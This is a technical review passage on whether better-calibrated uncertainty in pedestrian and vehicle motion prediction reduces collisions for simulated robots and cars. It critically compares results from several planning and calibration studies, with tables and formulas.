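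One predictor in the Zara scene allows a cleaner comparison, because its average position error was 0.42 metres with either training. Its calibration error fell from 0.177 to 0.046, and its collision rate fell from 16% to 12%, or from about 17 runs to 13, but the robot took 38% longer. Four fewer collisions could easily be due to chance, especially as many of the scenarios overlap in time. Most of the improvement in calibration was near the centre of the predictions, although the outer region probably matters more for avoiding collisions. The region that should hold 39% of true positions went from holding 67% to about 35%, while the region that should hold 99% went only from about 95% to 96%.

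The planner's settings may have limited the benefit as well. It estimates the chance of a collision by multiplying the predicted density of the pedestrian's position by the area in which the two bodies would touch, and it keeps this chance below 20%. If the predicted spread is a circle with standard deviation σ, the robot must keep a distance of at least

σ × √(−2 ln(2.5σ²))

from the predicted position, with the published body sizes and σ in metres. This distance never exceeds 0.54 metres, and above a spread of 0.63 metres the rule requires no distance at all. A separate rule always keeps the robot at least 0.8 metres away, so for circular spreads the probability limit has no effect. Predicted uncertainty then influences the path only through a cost that rises as the robot gets closer to a person, measured in standard deviations. Elongated spreads can make the probability limit matter.

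### When more uncertainty leads to riskier driving

In May 2026, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, changed the uncertainty on purpose and kept the planner the same. Their simulated wheeled robot drove 36 metres along a corridor while people walked past it and across its path. They made the uncertainty about people's future positions too small or too large, and did the same with the uncertainty about the robot's own position. Each combination had at least 100 runs. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

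| Uncertainty about people | Uncertainty about the robot | Reached the goal | Average predicted collision risk | Time spent too close to someone | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.8% | 47 s |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47 s |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.1% | 57 s |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.8% | 47 s |
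| Default | Default | 78.0% | Not reported | 4.2% | 48 s |

"Too close" means within 0.8 metres, the sum of the radii assigned to the robot and a person, and the study counts every such moment as a collision. The averages for closeness and travel time include only runs where the robot reached the goal, so they probably understate the danger in versions that often failed. The study includes no count of failures due to collisions.

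All four altered versions understated the collision risk. The closest to calibrated was the version with too much uncertainty about people and too little about the robot. It predicted an average risk of 1.6%, but the robot was too close to someone 4.1% of the time. This version also reached the goal most often. The robot was mostly slow rather than stuck, although Serfling and colleagues describe its behaviour as the "freezing robot" problem. The same setting was harder to justify in the moderately crowded corridor, where the trip took 63 seconds instead of 46 and the success rate stayed at about 99%. The share of time the robot was too close to someone fell from 3.1% to 2.5%.

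Making both uncertainties too large should have made the robot even more cautious. Instead it sped up, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. When the predicted positions cover a large area, the chance that the person is at any one spot becomes small, even at the most likely spot. If the robot heads straight for a person's predicted position and the combined spread is σ, the predicted chance of coming within 0.8 metres is

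1 − e^(−0.8² / (2σ²))

This is 72% for a spread of 0.5 metres, 27% for 1 metre and 3.5% for 3 metres. With a limit of 5%, the planner would accept a path straight towards the person once the spread exceeded about 2.5 metres. (One of the paper's formulas implies a limit of 5%, but another implies 95%.) A planner that has to stay outside a region around the person doesn't have this problem, because the region grows with the spread, which makes the planner more likely to stop.

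Dilution may not be the whole explanation. Too much uncertainty about the robot's own position also cut success from 88% to 47% when the uncertainty about people was too small. The researchers changed the position uncertainty through the localisation software's noise settings, and this may have made the position estimates themselves less accurate.

The study also reports Brier scores for the predicted collision risk, but they are a poor way to compare the versions because they mostly reflect how often the robot got close to people, which differed between versions. With both uncertainties too small, the score in the crowded corridor was 0.047, only slightly better than the 0.048 from always predicting no collision.

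In the least crowded corridor, every altered version reached the goal in at least 98% of runs. In the most crowded one, their success rates ranged from 47% to 95%. Serfling and colleagues found a narrower range, 48% to 78%, across three different planners with default settings.

### One correction for every surface

The clearest evidence that recalibration can prevent collisions comes from a much simpler robot. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* simulated it as a point that accelerates, builds up momentum and has to avoid walls. The robot's motion model was right on normal ground but not on slippery ground, where every movement was 30% larger than predicted. The researchers kept the model's predicted positions and multiplied only the predicted spread, by a factor chosen with conformal prediction. They ran each version 30 times on each of four maps.

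| Version | Coverage of 90% regions, normal ground | Coverage of 90% regions, slippery ground | Runs completed without a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0–33%, depending on the map |
| One factor everywhere | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| Factor depends on speed and command | 100% | 89–91% | 100% |
| Factor also depends on the view ahead | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

Without calibration, the robot picked up too much speed on slippery ground and hit walls. Using a single correction for both slippery and normal ground was even worse. The prediction regions still had too little coverage on slippery ground, and on normal ground they were 40 to 53 times larger than necessary. Every path the planner considered then overlapped a wall. Since all of them received the collision penalty, the planner chose mainly by distance to the goal and drove into obstacles. A planner that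 strictly prohibited overlap would probably have stopped instead.

Overly large regions can't be the whole reason for the failures. The version that adjusted for speed and command, but not for the view ahead, had regions about 60 times too large on normal ground and still completed every run, taking only 2–7% more steps than the best-calibrated version. It probably succeeded because its predicted uncertainty shrank when the robot slowed down, so the planner could find a safe path by driving slowly. Slowing down didn't have this benefit in the version that used one factor for everything.

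*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* also tests its method in only partly unfamiliar conditions. The best version had no data from the map it drove on, but it had data from similar slippery ground on the other three maps. The experiment assumed perfect obstacle detection, and only the robot moved.

### Cars in simulated traffic

The evidence for cars is weaker. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, February 2026) compared two path predictors in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving. The surrounding vehicles in these tests reacted to the car. Trajectron++ predicts paths from other road users' positions and movements. HAICU has the same basic design but can also use the detector's uncertainty about what an object is, such as a 70% chance of a cyclist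 and a 30% chance of a pedestrian. Both fed the same planner, which keeps the car outside a region meant to contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability.

A third predictor assumed that everyone would continue at their current velocity. In the table, time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept its current velocity, so a higher value is safer. Progress is relative to a human driver's.

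| Prediction horizon | Predictor | ECE | Time to collision | Progress | nuPlan score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Trajectron++ | 0.17 | 0.89 s | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 seconds | HAICU | 0.19 | 1.44 s | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 seconds | Constant velocity | 0.08 | 0.71 s | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 8 seconds | Trajectron++ | 0.13 | 1.19 s | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 8 seconds | HAICU | 0.13 | 2.52 s | 0.68 | 0.79 |
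| 8 seconds | Constant velocity | 0.14 | 1.69 s | 0.77 | 0.72 |

HAICU had the best overall score at both horizons, but the table provides little evidence that calibration was the reason. HAICU's ECE was the same as Trajectron++'s at 8 seconds, where its advantage over that model was largest, and slightly worse at 3 seconds. The test also can't show much about the effect of passing on class uncertainty, because nuPlan doesn't supply the class probabilities that HAICU was designed to use.

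Shah and colleagues argue that log loss, on which HAICU did better, is a better guide to planning than the accuracy of the predicted positions. The constant-velocity predictor is a counterexample, because the car drove better with it than with Trajectron++ despite its much higher log loss at 8 seconds (1,720 against 3.29). HAICU's advantage in time to collision is also very uncertain. At 8 seconds it was 1.33 seconds, with a standard error of about 0.76 if the two results are independent. The study reports no collision rates.

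A second experiment isolates the effect of the predicted spread much better. The researchers kept HAICU's predicted positions the same and multiplied its predicted variances by factors from 1/4 to 5, so the spread ranged from half to about 2.2 times the original.

| Variance multiplied by | Time to collision | Progress | nuPlan score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 2.27 s | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1/3 | 2.35 s | 0.68 | 0.77 |
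| 1 | 3.19 s | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.83 s | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.04 s | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU's original predictions were underconfident, because smaller variances gave a better score. But smaller variances also reduced the time to collision. If the original predictions were underconfident, better calibration let the car make more progress but with a smaller safety margin. They did not measure ECE after changing the variances, and the standard errors for time to collision were around 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. Scaling the variances of Trajectron++ had no consistent effect on time to collision, though its score was lowest with the largest variances.

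In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) calibrate the planner's output instead. Clearance is the smallest gap between the car and any other road user along the chosen path. On 150 recorded drives, they compared predicted with actual clearance, then found how much to subtract from the prediction so that the actual clearance would be at least the corrected value about 90% of the time. With a single predicted future, the correction was 1.43 metres. It fell to 0.03 metres when they averaged the worst 10% of many sampled futures, which already gives a more cautious prediction.

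A large correction leaves a planner with far fewer usable paths. In 150 other drives, 69% of paths had a corrected clearance of zero or more with the single prediction, compared with 87% with the worst-case average. The actual clearance was at least the corrected value in 93% of drives with the single prediction and 97% with the worst-case average. Both methods therefore met the 90% target, but a planner would have had to reject many more paths with the single prediction.

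Their closed-loop test did not use this correction. It ran 50 simulated scenarios in which the car switched to another path when the predicted clearance was negative and a better path was available. Collision results stayed the same, and the overall score fell slightly, from 0.944 to 0.940, mainly because the car made less progress. The average minimum clearance rose by less than 2 centimetres, which could be due to chance. The override seems nearly harmless, but the test does not show that calibration has no effect, because the rule that triggered the override was not calibrated.

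Some driving studies report fewer collisions after adding uncertainty estimates, but don't measure calibration. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, added estimates of map uncertainty to a driving model called VAD. The collision rate fell from 0.23% to 0.17%, and the share of planned positions outside the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. The researchers evaluated planned paths against recorded traffic, so the car's choices could not affect what happened next. They also changed how the model generates paths and added a filter that rejects those likely to cause a collision. The uncertainty estimates could be badly calibrated and still help the filter find the riskier paths.

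### Better lane-change probabilities without a driving test

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, August 2026) tests two models before and after recalibration, which isolates the effect of recalibration well, but it does not test a planner that uses their predictions. The models predicted whether a vehicle on a motorway would keep its lane or move left or right within the next four seconds. The data came from highD, a collection of vehicle paths filmed by drones.

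| Model | ECE, original | ECE, isotonic regression | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.093 | 0.036 | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.056 | 0.022 | 94.4% | 95.0% |

Isotonic regression cut ECE by about 60% in both models and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Recalibration could help some decisions more than the average suggests. Before recalibration, when the gradient-boosting model predicted a 20–40% chance of a lane change, vehicles changed lane considerably more often. A car programmed to leave more room at a 40% chance would often have responded too late. But no car acted on these predictions, so the study can't show whether recalibration would have prevented a collision or only caused more braking.

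The probabilities might not be right on a real motorway either. The accuracy tests used a sample with far more lane changes than ordinary driving, and the calibration test appears to have used the same sample, since the accuracy figures match. If two thirds of the test cases involve a lane change but only 2% of four-second periods on the road do, Calzone's prevalence adjustment would turn a calibrated 50% in the sample into about 1% on the road. A car that used the sample's probabilities would keep slowing down for vehicles that stayed in their lanes. Kılınç and colleagues recommend testing the method in real driving.

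### Unfamiliar scenes and rare collisions

Calibration often gets worse in unfamiliar places. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained their newest predictor on three of the four scenes and tested it on the remaining one. With their training method, the average calibration error was 0.152, compared with 0.056 when they trained and tested on the same scene. The usual training had a higher average error on unfamiliar scenes, 0.196, though it did better than the new method in the Zara scene. The researchers did not report how the robot drove with these predictors.

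For cars, the right correction can differ greatly between cities. With a single predicted future, Chang and Ahmed needed to subtract 0.15 metres from the predicted clearance in Pittsburgh but 2.70 metres in Singapore. A predicted gap of 1.2 metres would shrink to 1.05 metres in Pittsburgh and to less than zero in Singapore. The Singapore figure depends on a few large errors among only 50 drives, so it may reflect rare events more than the city itself. With the worst-case average, the correction stayed between 0.02 and 0.24 metres in all three cities.

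A study from October 2026 shows that catching most of the dangerous cases can have serious drawbacks. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image-and-text models to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The images, from the driving simulator CARLA, showed situations such as a pedestrian on the road or a wall across it. The test scenarios were new but belonged to the same three types as the calibration data. The figures below are for Qwen, one of the two models tested.

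| Version | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Calibration of the model's own score | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| New score and calibration | 89.6% | 51.8% |

For the full method, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each image and calibrated its score. They set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths and gave more weight to similar past scenes. Among 2,489 unsafe images, misses fell from about 2,370 to 260. Among 12,832 safe images, false alarms rose from about 40 to 6,650. Calibrating the original score would have been useless in practice because the monitor flagged nearly everything. That original score separated safe from unsafe paths too poorly for any threshold to work well.

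Unsafe paths appeared in 16% of the test images but would be much rarer in ordinary traffic, so the ratio of false alarms to correct ones would be much higher there. If only one moment in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise almost 5,800 false alarms for every correct one. Marques and colleagues scored the monitor on recorded simulations without letting it stop the car, so they could not count the collisions it might prevent or the ones that unnecessary braking might cause.

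None of these studies uses crash records from road fleets or official crash investigations. Mao and colleagues say they used simulators and a small model car partly because real driving data rarely contain enough safety violations. A fleet operator could compare two versions of its software that differ only in calibration, but if the original version had one serious collision per million kilometres and recalibration reduced that rate by a fifth, each version would need to drive about 350 million kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common, but the operator would first have to show that reducing them also reduces collisions.

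Crash investigators can't tell from a single crash whether a prediction was miscalibrated. If a car's software put the chance of a pedestrian stepping into the road at 2% just before one did, investigators would need its predictions from thousands of similar moments, including all those in which no pedestrian stepped out, to judge whether 2% was too low.
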